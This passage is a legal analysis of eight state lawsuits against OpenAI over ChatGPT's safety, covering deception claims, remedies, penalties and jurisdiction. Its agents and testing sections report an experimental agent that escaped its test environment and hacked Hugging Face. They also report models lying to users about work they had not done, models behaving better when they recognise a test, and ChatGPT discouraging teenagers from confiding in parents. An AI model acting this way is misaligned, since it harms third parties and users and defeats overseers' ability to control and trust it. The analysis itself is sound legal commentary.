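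A state could use this to argue that OpenAI's testing missed a danger its own staff had noticed. OpenAI can reply that it never promised tests that catch everything, and that a company trying to deceive people would not have published the failure. The outcome may depend on how strongly OpenAI described its testing to consumers before April 2025.

OpenAI told Levy that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. A parent might take this to mean that OpenAI keeps younger children out, but people have been able to use ChatGPT without an account since April 2024, and a child who opens an account can give a false date of birth. OpenAI may answer that the age limit is a condition of use and doesn't imply that anyone is checking. Whether parents understand it that way is a question of fact, which a survey could help to answer.

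McCuskey went further, saying "There is no age verification" in a news release that Carolino quotes. That was more accurate in 2024 than in October 2026. Since January 2026 OpenAI has estimated users' ages from their accounts and behavior, and has applied its teenage settings to people who seem to be under 18. Adults whom the system misjudges can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. McCuskey's claim is defensible if "verification" means proof, because OpenAI still doesn't ask every user for proof of age.

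Parental controls are a more promising target, because OpenAI promotes them directly to parents. Florida's 83-page complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page about them, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). The Florida Attorney General responds, "Not so." The page is public, so any of the eight states could cite it. But OpenAI introduced the controls only in September 2025, so statements about them can't have misled anyone during ChatGPT's first three years.

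The allegation about medical advice concerns reliability. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 as its best model yet for health questions, but added that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. ChatGPT also displays a notice that it can make mistakes. Such notices weaken a deception claim only if they change the impression consumers take away. A person who reads that ChatGPT makes mistakes may expect a wrong date or a bad sum, but not to be told that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe.

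The states also accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known risks, Xinhua reported. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged on its website that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of a model's safety training may weaken as the exchange grows. This is a serious defect because some unhappy teenagers use ChatGPT for hours. The post shows that OpenAI knew of the risk, but it also lets OpenAI argue that it told the public. Meta tried a similar argument in New Mexico, and the judge concluded that its reports were too hard to find to correct what it had told people. OpenAI's argument may fail for the same reason if ChatGPT itself gave parents no such warning. The states' claim is even harder to prove in Arizona, Iowa and Kansas, which require intent or wilfulness for omissions.

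### One safety statement, element by element

The states summarize OpenAI's message as "puts safety first", but a court will want OpenAI's own words. Altman published a close match on the company's website in September 2025: "We prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens". The table applies the usual test for deception to that sentence under West Virginia's act.

| Element | What the state can use | What it must still prove |
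|---|---|---|
| A statement made in trade or commerce | The chief executive published it on the company's website, about its main product | That the sentence, or marketing with the same message, reached West Virginians |
| Likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Parents could take it to mean that OpenAI favors safety whenever a teenager is at risk | That this reading is reasonable, although the sentence mentions only privacy and freedom |
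| Contradicted by the facts | Reports of harmful conversations and of teenage protections that do not work | That OpenAI put something else ahead of teenagers' safety at the relevant time |
| Material | Most parents care whether a product is safe for their child, and the FTC presumes that express claims matter to consumers | Probably little more |
| State of mind | The act's main ban does not mention one | Nothing for a basic violation |
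| Reliance and loss | The attorney general does not need them to obtain an order | Nothing for an order |

West Virginia is likely to have more trouble with the meaning of Altman's sentence than with its reach. The states' central accusation is that OpenAI put profit ahead of safety, but Altman compared safety only with privacy and freedom. If OpenAI monitored teenagers' conversations more closely than adults', the sentence would be true as written, even if the company had also rushed a product to market. West Virginia would have to persuade the court that parents hear a broader promise, which is plausible because few people would read "we prioritize safety" and conclude that revenue might still come first.

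Timing is another difficulty. Adam Raine, whose parents were the first to sue OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, died in April 2025, five months before Altman's post. The state can use his death to show that OpenAI knew of a danger when Altman wrote the sentence, but not that OpenAI failed to follow a priority it announced later. To prove that failure, the state needs conversations or company decisions from after September 2025, ideally an internal message in which a manager delayed a protection for teenagers because it would reduce use of the product.

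OpenAI would probably also call the sentence puffery, since a priority can't be measured. But in the same post, Altman wrote that the company would train ChatGPT not to flirt with teenagers, and not to discuss suicide or self-harm with them even in creative writing. A state can test both promises by opening accounts as a 15-year-old and recording ChatGPT's replies.

Courts in other states would judge the same sentence differently. Idaho would also have to show that OpenAI was at least careless. Arizona's test of the least sophisticated reader makes the broad reading easier to defend. Iowa's reasonable-basis rule may not cover a statement about priorities. The rule is a much better fit for the LinkedIn post that Florida challenges, because that post describes what the product does.

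### Agreeable design and simulated compassion

According to Xinhua, the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate human compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. Such a design could be unlawful even if OpenAI had never advertised ChatGPT as safe. Under Iowa's test for unfairness, the dispute would be about whether the design caused injury that users could not avoid and that its benefits did not outweigh.

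Suicide and psychosis are plainly substantial injuries, but emotional dependence is harder to count as one. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC wrote that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, though unwarranted risks to health and safety can. The states therefore have a better case if they present a chatbot's agreeable design as a health risk than if they object that teenagers become too attached to it.

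OpenAI can argue that an adult can avoid any harm by closing the app. This argument works for someone who finds the flattery irritating, but it is much weaker for a person in the early stages of a delusion, who will tend to see a chatbot's agreement as confirmation, or for a 13-year-old who can't tell real sympathy from imitation. Parents can't easily step in either, because the conversations are private and linking a parent's account to a child's is optional.

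OpenAI has good evidence that the benefits are real. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained about losing the older model's warmth that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A state could present the same complaints as evidence of unhealthy attachment. It could also point out that OpenAI withdrew the flattering April 2025 update in less than a week, so reducing flattery was technically possible and apparently not very expensive. The state would still have to show that a less agreeable ChatGPT would have prevented serious harm.

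Of the three states without a general ban on unfair practices, Arkansas has the most useful wording, because its act forbids knowingly exploiting consumers who cannot protect themselves. The word "knowingly" makes the provision harder to apply, because OpenAI did not know the age or state of mind of every user, although its age estimates may now give it some of that knowledge.

Arizona's most distinctive allegation, as Levy reported, is that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and at times discourages them from sharing it with parents, authorities or friends. This is among the most serious allegations in the eight suits because parents can't correct a chatbot's bad advice if their teenager has learned to keep the conversations secret. Raine's parents made a similar allegation in their own suit, quoting a reply in which ChatGPT told their son that it was wise,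 for the time being, not to open up to his mother.

The phrase "at times" leaves open how often ChatGPT discourages users from confiding in others. If it does so in one of every 20,000 conversations about family trouble, OpenAI could call it a rare error that no testing would have caught. A rate of one in 20 would look like a property of the design. Arizona could estimate the rate by running the same few hundred scripted conversations on test accounts set up for teenagers. A high rate would also support a deception claim, because OpenAI published principles in December 2025 stating that ChatGPT should encourage users under 18 to seek support from people they trust offline.

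### Deaths, medical advice and violence

Iowa's petition relies partly on other people's lawsuits. According to Opsahl, it cites one by parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child to commit suicide, and the case of a teenager who died of an overdose after, his parents say, ChatGPT told him that a combination of drugs was safe. Allegations from another case prove nothing until someone produces the conversations and a witness to authenticate them. OpenAI has also disputed the Raines' account, telling the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times.

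Iowa does not have to prove who or what caused either death. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, a transcript in which it encourages self-harm helps show that the statement was misleading, regardless of the teenager's other problems. The crisis referrals help OpenAI less here than they would in a wrongful death suit, because most parents would not call a product safe if it recommends a helpline and then returns to the harmful subject.

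Both deaths happened in California, however. Iowa can use them to show that OpenAI had notice of a danger, but it will need evidence about Iowans to support penalties for violations in Iowa. The young man who died of an overdose was 19, so his case offers little support for an argument about minors, though it is relevant to what OpenAI told adults about reliability.

The allegation about medical advice would be stronger with data on how often ChatGPT gives dangerous answers, because single cases are hard to interpret. In 2025, doctors described a 60-year-old man who spent three weeks in hospital after using sodium bromide, which is toxic, in place of table salt for three months. He said he had consulted ChatGPT, but the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, it suggested bromide and gave no specific health warning. A state could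 have doctors grade ChatGPT's answers to a large set of common health questions. A court could then compare the error rate with OpenAI's advertising.

The allegations about violence fit consumer law less well. The states say ChatGPT has helped users plan attacks, including mass shootings. The victims were not OpenAI's customers and had no assurance of safety to rely on, and the users who planned the attacks got the help they asked for. The transcripts can still contradict a statement that ChatGPT refuses dangerous requests, but they would be stronger evidence in a negligence or nuisance claim like Florida's.

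### Research on delusions and critical thinking

According to Carolino, the attorneys general cited recent research when they said that ChatGPT can spur paranoia and delusions and weaken critical thinking. The best figures on delusions probably come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

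These estimates show that OpenAI knew how many vulnerable people used ChatGPT, which should help the suits in states where the law requires proof of knowledge. They also make it harder to dismiss the harmful conversations as rare events that no company could have foreseen. They do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because psychosis and suicidal thoughts are common enough that any product with 800 million users will have many users who experience them.

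The research on critical thinking is much less useful to the states. In a widely reported 2025 study from the MIT Media Lab, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions while writing and had the most trouble quoting their essays afterwards. The sample was small, and weaker connectivity during one task does not mean lasting damage. People also naturally remember less of an essay that software wrote for them. Even a solid finding would matter only if OpenAI had told consumers the opposite, for example by promising that ChatGPT makes students better thinkers.

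### Autonomous agents

The states also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked into other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. One complaint calls them "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune. Idaho's complaint lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the results of OpenAI's alleged recklessness.

OpenAI does not dispute that the main incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face, happened. The model got into several computer networks before hacking Hugging Face for days, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The facts are therefore easier to prove than the harm in most private conversations, but harder to connect to a consumer, partly because OpenAI was not selling the experimental model.

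If OpenAI told customers that it keeps its models under control before release, a model that escaped control during testing is evidence against that statement. The allegation that models lied to human users could be even more useful to the states if those users were paying customers and OpenAI knew that its agents sometimes reported work they had not done. A business would want to know about such false reports before buying an agent to handle its accounts.

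Idaho's warning about civilization is much further from consumer law. OpenAI would have misled buyers about a future catastrophe, in the ordinary sense, only if it had denied the risk, and Altman has discussed such risks in public for years. The passage may help a judge understand why the state considers the case urgent. OpenAI could also use it to argue that Idaho is using a law about dishonest selling to regulate the development of AI.

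### OpenAI's reply

In response to the suits, OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect", Newsroom America reported. It told Levy that the teenage version of ChatGPT reduces exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content. ChatGPT also reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, and outside experts review the company's policies and the model's behavior. On the agents, OpenAI said it was reviewing its "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident.

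The main safeguard is ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026 with parental controls and stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune noted that all the allegations in the suits may concern events before then. The states replied that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. In early October, the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of the new protections do not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

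The August 2026 improvements in ChatGPT for Teens cannot defeat claims about earlier conduct, such as a false statement made in 2025. They matter more to what a court should order now, since a judge has less reason to demand changes that a company has already made. The states may also want to use ChatGPT for Teens as proof that OpenAI could have built a safer product earlier. Courts usually do not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove fault, because that would punish companies for making them. Many do allow such evidence if the company claims that a safer design was not feasible.

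OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. If these figures are right, the typical teenager uses ChatGPT far less than Instagram or TikTok, and mostly for things that parents approve of. The figures are a fair answer to any suggestion that teenagers in general are hooked on ChatGPT.

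These figures provide little information about the teenagers at the center of the suits. A student who uses ChatGPT for chemistry homework can also use it at night to talk about suicide, and would still be counted among the nine in ten. Averages also hide heavy users. If 98% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 2% spent four hours, the average would be 14.6 minutes. The states need to know how many teenagers have very long conversations, because OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in them.

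The figures also depend on OpenAI's ability to identify teenagers. They would miss a 12-year-old who claimed to be 25 if the system failed to detect the child's real age. And if OpenAI can measure how long teenagers spend on ChatGPT, it must know or have inferred that particular accounts belong to them. This could help Nebraska, whose design code treats a company's inferences about a user's age as actual knowledge.

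## The orders, penalties and damages the states asked for

All eight states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices, as Katz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. Arkansas, Idaho and Iowa also want their courts to restrict how the company develops or tests its most advanced models. New Mexico won no such restrictions from Meta, and judges may struggle to connect them to a law about honest selling.

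### What each state requested

The Arkansas entries in the table come from Stan (2026), *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. Those for Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska come from *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (Radar Digital, 2026), a short article on a digital business site. Its penalty figures for Idaho and Iowa match the maximums in those states' acts, which makes the rest of its account easier to trust. "Not reported" means only that these articles do not attribute such a request to the state. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints, so the requests may overlap more than the table shows.

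| State and court | Money | ChatGPT and user data | Developing and testing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, Maricopa County | Penalties | Safety changes | Not reported |
| Arkansas, Faulkner County | Penalties, money back for users, damages | Safety changes | No testing of the most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that safeguards work, and no self-improving models until OpenAI shows they will follow human values |
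| Idaho, Ada County | Penalties | Safety changes | No deployment or testing of advanced models outside secure environments, with independent checks and incident reports |
| Iowa, Polk County | Penalties, money back for consumers | Safety changes, deletion of Iowans' data, conditions on collecting sensitive data | No new tests of advanced models until third parties verify the safeguards |
| Kansas, Shawnee County | Penalties | Safety changes | Not reported |
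| Montana, Lewis and Clark County | Penalties | Safety changes | Not reported |
| Nebraska, Buffalo County | Penalties | Safety changes, with duties on age, parental controls and harmful features | Not reported |
| West Virginia, Mason County | Penalties | Safety changes | Not reported |

Iowa's request about data is unusually broad, covering everything OpenAI obtained from the state's residents before a ruling. Iowa presumably reasons that a company should not keep what it gained by deceiving people, but many adults knew what they were sharing and may want to keep their old conversations. Families suing OpenAI may also need some of those conversations as evidence.

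Deleting a stored conversation does not remove what a model has learned from it. A 2021 FTC settlement required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures, along with some of the pictures themselves. If an Iowa judge imposed the same requirement for ChatGPT, OpenAI might have to retrain its models because of data from a state with about 1% of the American population.

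Iowa also wants OpenAI to verify ages, explain how it uses data and obtain informed consent before collecting sensitive personal information. These conditions partly conflict, because a company that checks ages with identity documents has to collect more of that information.

Arkansas and Montana add claims under state privacy laws. Arkansas sues under its Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, alleging that OpenAI collects children's data without proper age checks and keeps it too long. That claim would directly support an order to shorten how long OpenAI keeps the data, without any argument about advertising.

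### Damages, restitution and penalties

Of the eight states, these accounts name only Arkansas as seeking damages. Xinhua reported that "the lawsuits" seek civil penalties and damages, which implies that every state asked for both. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) mentioned only financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. Iowa is seeking reimbursement as restitution, not damages.

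Suppose someone pays $20 for a month of ChatGPT, follows its bad tax advice and has to pay a $900 fine. Restitution would return the $20. Damages could also cover the $900, but only if the state proved that the advice caused the loss. A civil penalty would not depend on either amount. Bernard and Hendrix list poor tax advice among the harms in the complaints, though most of the examples involve physical danger.

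Restitution would recover little because most people use the product for free. Damages could cover larger losses, such as a hospital bill, but would raise the question of whether the product caused those losses, which a consumer protection suit mostly avoids. Arkansas could still win penalties if its claim for damages failed.

The reported requests do not include disgorgement, but some of the acts allow it. An Arizona court can make a company surrender its gross receipts from an unlawful practice, not just its profits, which would matter if ChatGPT ran at a loss there. An Iowa court can order disgorgement if it can't find the consumers or the cost of repaying them would outweigh the benefit. The Arizona, Idaho and Iowa acts also let the attorney general recover legal costs.

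### From a false statement to a design order

A court cannot order a company to redesign a product merely because the company lied about it. The Arizona and Iowa acts allow orders "necessary to prevent" unlawful practices, so a state has to explain why a narrower order would not be enough.

Federal precedents give the states some basis for seeking broad orders. In *FTC v. National Lead* (1957), the Supreme Court wrote that companies caught breaking the FTC Act "must expect some fencing in", meaning that an order can cover somewhat more than the original violation so that the company cannot repeat it in a new form. But under *Jacob Siegel v. FTC* (1946), the remedy must be reasonably related to the unlawful practice.

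Florida challenges a LinkedIn post that said "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". If a court found that sentence deceptive because some important protections worked only after a parent had linked an account, the narrowest order would ban it and any other sentence with the same meaning. OpenAI could comply quickly by deleting the post, without changing ChatGPT. Alternatively, it could keep the sentence and switch the protections on for every teenager.

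Courts can also order a company to warn consumers who would otherwise keep believing something false. In *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977), a federal appeals court upheld such an order against the maker of Listerine, which had advertised the mouthwash for decades as a defense against colds. The company had to spend about $10 million on advertisements stating that Listerine did not prevent colds. A similar order could require OpenAI to tell parents, on the page where they set up a teenager's account, that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

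If a court orders a company to rebuild a feature, the company can no longer choose to change what it tells users instead. A state seeking such an order therefore needs to explain why different wording would not work, and its best argument is that the person in danger would not act on it. A notice on a sign-up page would do little to protect a 13-year-old who has been talking to ChatGPT about suicide for four hours. The court could instead order OpenAI to make ChatGPT end such conversations or alert a parent.

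A finding that the design itself is unfair supports that kind of order more directly than a finding of deception does. Arkansas and Idaho have no general ban on unfair practices, yet they have asked for some of the most ambitious orders. Nebraska is in a better position because its design code already requires companies to offer options for limiting certain features. A judge there can order OpenAI to obey the code without first deciding what would cure a misleading advertisement.

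Even a judge who has found serious harm may stop well short of a full redesign, as New Mexico's did with Meta.

### How specific an order must be

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do or stop doing, and many states have copied the rule. The defendant must be able to tell from the order itself what would put it in contempt. Such an order can be hard to write. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Florida asks the court to prevent OpenAI from continuing to misrepresent ChatGPT as safe. OpenAI could not tell from an order in those words whether it could still write that ChatGPT has "age-appropriate protections".

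The FTC lost on this point in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). The commission had ordered a small medical laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" data security program. A federal appeals court threw out the order because the order did not prohibit any particular act and gave a judge no standard for deciding whether the program was good enough. An order requiring OpenAI to adopt "adequate safeguards" for teenagers would have the same weakness.

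Chatbots pose a problem that the laboratory did not, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If an order barred ChatGPT from ever encouraging self-harm, a single bad answer among millions could put OpenAI in contempt. A maximum failure rate would be fairer, but the court would have to publicly accept that some failures are tolerable. The court could also require a particular mechanism, such as a message to a linked parent within ten minutes of a teenager describing a suicide plan. OpenAI would then know exactly what to build, but the order might become outdated when the product changed.

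Checking compliance gets harder with each step. A paralegal can look for a banned sentence on OpenAI's website, and an investigator with a test account can see whether a warning appears. To check a failure rate, someone has to run many scripted conversations on teenage accounts, grade the answers and repeat the work after every major update. If 300 conversations produced no failures, the court could be about 95% confident that the true rate on those scripts was below 1%. But a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 100 failures per 10,000 real conversations of that kind, so the test would have to be much larger.

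Courts have supervised software before. The 2002 judgment in the federal antitrust case against Microsoft created a three-member technical committee with access to the company's source code, and supervision lasted until 2011. An outside monitor for ChatGPT is therefore possible, provided the state defines what the monitor would measure. New Mexico failed to do this in its case against Meta.

A company that breaks an order can face contempt and further penalties. In Iowa the penalties can reach $5,000 for each day of an intentional violation, or about $1.8 million a year. That is a small sum for OpenAI, so the court would have to rely on larger contempt fines if the company resisted.

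### Limits on testing advanced models

The requests about testing respond mainly to the July break-in at Hugging Face. In an August letter about the break-in, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that OpenAI had run an agent without the classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous activity) that it uses in its public products. The office said that OpenAI had not confirmed that the test environment was isolated from the internet, and that the agent escaped by exploiting a software vulnerability.

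Idaho's request on testing fits these facts better than the other two states' requests. It would confine advanced models to secure environments, require independent checks of those environments, and require reports when a system exceeds its controls or gains unauthorized access. A judge could make these terms more precise, for example by requiring OpenAI to have an outside firm try to break out of the environment before each test and to report any escape within 72 hours.

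Arkansas and Iowa want OpenAI to stop testing until outsiders confirm that its safeguards work. The agents that reached Hugging Face's servers were running a security test, according to Stan. Developers use tests to learn whether a model is dangerous, so an order that stopped all such tests but allowed OpenAI to release models could make the public less safe. The two states would need an exception for safety tests in a secure environment, which would bring their requests close to Idaho's.

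All three states must also explain how OpenAI's tests of experimental models relate to consumers. A court could ban a false claim that OpenAI keeps those models under control, but it is much less clear that the court could stop the tests.

Florida went further in September 2026, when it asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development while its case is pending, Stan reported. To get such an order, a state generally has to show that it will probably win at trial and that serious harm would occur in the meantime.

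### The request about self-improving models

The most unusual request is that courts bar OpenAI "from developing AI models that can improve themselves" unless the company can ensure that the models are "aligned with human values". This wording is a Reuters journalist's summary, quoted by Newsroom America, and the proposed order may be more precise.

Accounts differ on which states made the request about self-improving models. Newsroom America attributes it to "the states" in general, while Xinhua reported that only some of the demands concern such models. Stan and Katz both name Arkansas, the only state these accounts identify with the request. Idaho and Iowa made a separate request for limits on testing.

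The fear behind the request is reasonable, because a model that helps design its successor could pass on a hidden flaw, and each generation could be harder for people to check than the last. But an Arkansas judge must find a link between that danger and a violation of the Arkansas Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

The deception claim only weakly supports a ban on building a whole class of models. If OpenAI misled Arkansans about its control over its models, the obvious remedy is to stop or correct the misleading statements. A ban would go far beyond fencing in, because it would cover models OpenAI had never advertised or sold. Unconscionability does not help much either, since it concerns taking advantage of a consumer and these models have no consumers yet. Arkansas would have a stronger case for an order barring OpenAI from selling a self-improving agent to people in the state until it had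 evidence for its safety claims.

Another problem is that a court in Faulkner County would be deciding what OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, may build for users all over the world. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish a company in order to change its lawful conduct in other states. That case was about punitive damages, but OpenAI can make the same argument against an injunction.

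A court would also struggle to administer the ban, partly because the phrase "improve themselves" is unclear. It arguably covers a model that fixes, at an engineer's request, a bug in the software that trains its successor, and a chatbot that keeps notes on a user and gives better answers the next day. A workable order would have to name particular activities, such as a model changing its own training code without a person's approval.

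"Aligned with human values" is even harder to apply, because people disagree about values and no accepted test measures alignment as a whole. Developers can measure narrower things, such as how often a model lies about its work or resists being switched off in a simulation, but even those results are uncertain. OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognize a test and behave better because of it. If "ensure" means a guarantee, OpenAI could never meet the condition, and the order would amount to a permanent ban.

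After *LabMD*, an appeals court seems unlikely to approve an order in the words that Reuters reported. Arkansas could still trade the request in settlement talks for something more practical, such as outside audits of OpenAI's internal agents.

### The maximum penalty in each state

The table shows what each consumer protection act allows in a suit by the attorney general. For Nebraska it also includes the design code.

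| State | Maximum per violation | State of mind needed for a penalty | Increase or special rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | $10,000 | Wilful, meaning that the company knew or should have known | None in the main penalty clause |
| Arkansas | $10,000 | None in the main penalty clause | Up to $10,000 more if the victim is older or disabled |
| Idaho | $5,000 | Knew or should have known, as in the ban itself | Higher awards for older and disabled people only in private suits |
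| Iowa | $40,000 | None, except for omissions | Up to $5,000 more if the victim is older; repeating conduct to more people does not by itself add violations |
| Kansas | $10,000 | None in the main penalty clause | Up to $10,000 more for older, disabled and some other protected consumers; some continuing practices count once a day |
| Montana | $10,000 | Wilful, meaning that the company knew or should have known | None in the main penalty clause |
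| Nebraska | $2,000 under the consumer protection acts, $50,000 under the design code | None in the main penalty clause | None in the main penalty clause |
| West Virginia | $5,000 | Repeated and wilful violations | No penalty for violations more than four years before the suit |

The increases are for older and disabled people, although the suits focus on teenagers. Arkansas has still asked for its extra $10,000, which could apply if an older person followed dangerous medical advice. West Virginia's four-year limit does not help OpenAI, because ChatGPT launched in November 2022, less than four years before the suit.

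The attorneys general clearly chose some of their language with the willfulness requirements for penalties in mind. In its headline, Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes them as accusing the company of "Willful, Dangerous, Reckless, and Unlawful Conduct". In most of the eight states, a basic violation requires only that the conduct be unlawful, but Arizona, Montana and West Virginia must also prove it was willful to collect a penalty. Arizona and Montana can meet that requirement by proving carelessness.

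### How to count violations

The maximum penalty per violation matters less than what counts as a violation. Suppose a state with a $10,000 maximum proves that OpenAI published five false safety statements on its website and left them there for 300 days. During that time, 40,000 teenagers in the state used ChatGPT, and each saw all five.

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
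|---|---|---|
| Each statement | 5 | $50,000 |
| Each statement on each day | 1,500 | $15 million |
| Each user | 40,000 | $400 million |
| Each statement to each user | 200,000 | $2 billion |
| Each user on each day | 12 million | $120 billion |

The penalty for the same conduct could vary enormously depending on how violations are counted. Iowa's rule on repeated conduct suggests counting by statement, as in the first row, so the five statements would bring at most $200,000 in penalties at $40,000 per violation. If Nebraska counted by user, it could ask for $80 million, or 400 times as much, even though its $2,000 maximum per violation is a twentieth of Iowa's. Kansas counts a continuing practice once a day if the state does not tie it to a particular transaction, which suggests the second row.

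Courts elsewhere have often counted violations by the number of people or documents. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each customer, however many lies the salesman told that customer. New Mexico's jury also counted people, but only those whom Meta's conduct had affected. In 2012, an Arkansas judge counted the 4,569 letters that Johnson & Johnson's drug subsidiary had sent to doctors about the antipsychotic Risperdal, and set a penalty of $2,500 for each, or about $11.4 million. The state's Supreme Court threw out that penalty in 2014 because of a mistake about evidence.

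A judge does not have to impose the maximum. The U.S. Constitution also forbids excessive fines, and the Supreme Court held in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that this ban applies to the states. No court would approve the $120 billion in the last row. A realistic total would probably depend on how many people a state could show had seen a false statement, so OpenAI's records of its users in each state will be important evidence.

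### Where the money would go

Families whose children died would receive nothing automatically from the civil penalties. They would have to win their own suits.

In several states, the penalties help pay for more cases. Arizona and Idaho have consumer protection funds that support the attorney general's work, and Iowa has a fund for consumer education and litigation. Montana uses penalties first for consumer protection and sends any excess to its general budget. This lets a small office take on a large company, but it also gives the office a financial reason to prefer penalties to restitution.

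Nebraska is different because its constitution gives penalties to public schools in the county where a court imposes them. The state sued in Buffalo County, so a large penalty could benefit schools there.

Private lawyers may also take a share of any recovery. The Iowa Attorney General's April 2026 request to hire outside counsel did not include a percentage. The Attorney General predicted depositions at numerous companies and legal questions that no court had yet decided, so the firm could spend years on the case before earning anything.

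## OpenAI's defences and how courts have ruled on them

News reports up to early December 2026 mention no motion to dismiss, formal answer or attempt at removal (a transfer to federal court) by OpenAI in any of the eight cases, though reporters may have missed some filings. Any account of its defenses in those cases is therefore a prediction, but OpenAI has already fought Florida over removal and defended itself against families in court. Newsroom America expects it to argue, as Meta did, that its product's output is protected speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that it has since added safeguards.

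Most of the rulings that could guide the eight judges are on motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the state's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. A state that defeats the motion can continue its case but has not yet proved anything.

### Removal to federal court

A defendant can remove a case from state court to federal court only if it could have started in federal court. Companies usually remove cases on the ground that the parties are citizens of different states. The Supreme Court has long held that a state is not a citizen of any state, so OpenAI cannot use that ground. In *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Court also held that a state's suit for restitution is not a "mass action", which defendants can remove under a 2005 federal law.

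OpenAI's remaining option is to argue that a state's claim depends on federal law, as it tried to do in Florida. On 2 July 2026 it removed the state's suit to the federal court in Fort Pierce (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). OpenAI argued that the count based on COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, brought the whole case under federal jurisdiction. Florida called the removal "preposterous" and asked Judge Aileen Cannon to send the case back to state court (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*).

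She did so in September, for two reasons reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). First, state consumer protection claims do not fall under federal jurisdiction merely because they rest on a violation of federal law. Second, the case did not meet the test for "complete preemption", a rare doctrine under which federal law takes over a field so thoroughly that even a state claim counts as federal.

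The removal delayed Florida's case by about ten weeks. Federal law generally bars appeals from orders like Cannon's, so another judge could still disagree with her. But OpenAI would probably have weaker grounds for removing the eight newer cases, which rest on state law. Arkansas's privacy count, for example, relies on the state's own children's privacy act. A defendant normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to remove a case. If the states served their papers promptly, that period ended in November, although a state could reopen it by adding a federal claim later.

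### Personal jurisdiction

OpenAI could also argue that a court in Iowa or Montana has no power over a company based in San Francisco. Under the U.S. Constitution, a state court can hear a case against an out-of-state company if the company deliberately did business in the state and the claims "arise out of or relate to" that business. TikTok has raised this defense in at least three of the eight states and lost each time.

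The fullest ruling is the Iowa Supreme Court's unanimous decision of 23 January in *State of Iowa ex rel. Attorney General Brenna Bird v. TikTok, Inc* (2026). TikTok argued that its terms of service were a standard national contract and that Iowans had chosen to download the app from other companies' stores. The court answered that TikTok had continuing contracts with hundreds of thousands of Iowans, collected their location data and used it to sell advertising aimed at them. The state's claim concerned an allegedly false age rating that had helped persuade Iowa families to sign up. The court also decided that having to face suits in many states did not make this one unfair to a multinational company.

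OpenAI's jurisdictional defence is weaker than TikTok's in one respect, because OpenAI sells monthly subscriptions directly to people in each state. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against TikTok Can Proceed in Nevada*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2025) attacked the reasoning of a similar Nevada decision but still concluded that online publishers' jurisdictional challenges are "destined to fail".

The defense is stronger against Iowa's separate count on testing autonomous agents. The model that broke into Hugging Face was not on sale, and no Iowan subscribed to ChatGPT because of that test. In *Ford Motor v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court let Montana courts hear a case about a car that Ford had first sold elsewhere, but Ford had marketed the same model in Montana and the crash happened there. Iowa could connect the tests to its residents by arguing that OpenAI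 misled them about how it controls its models, but the count would then depend on proving deception.

### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

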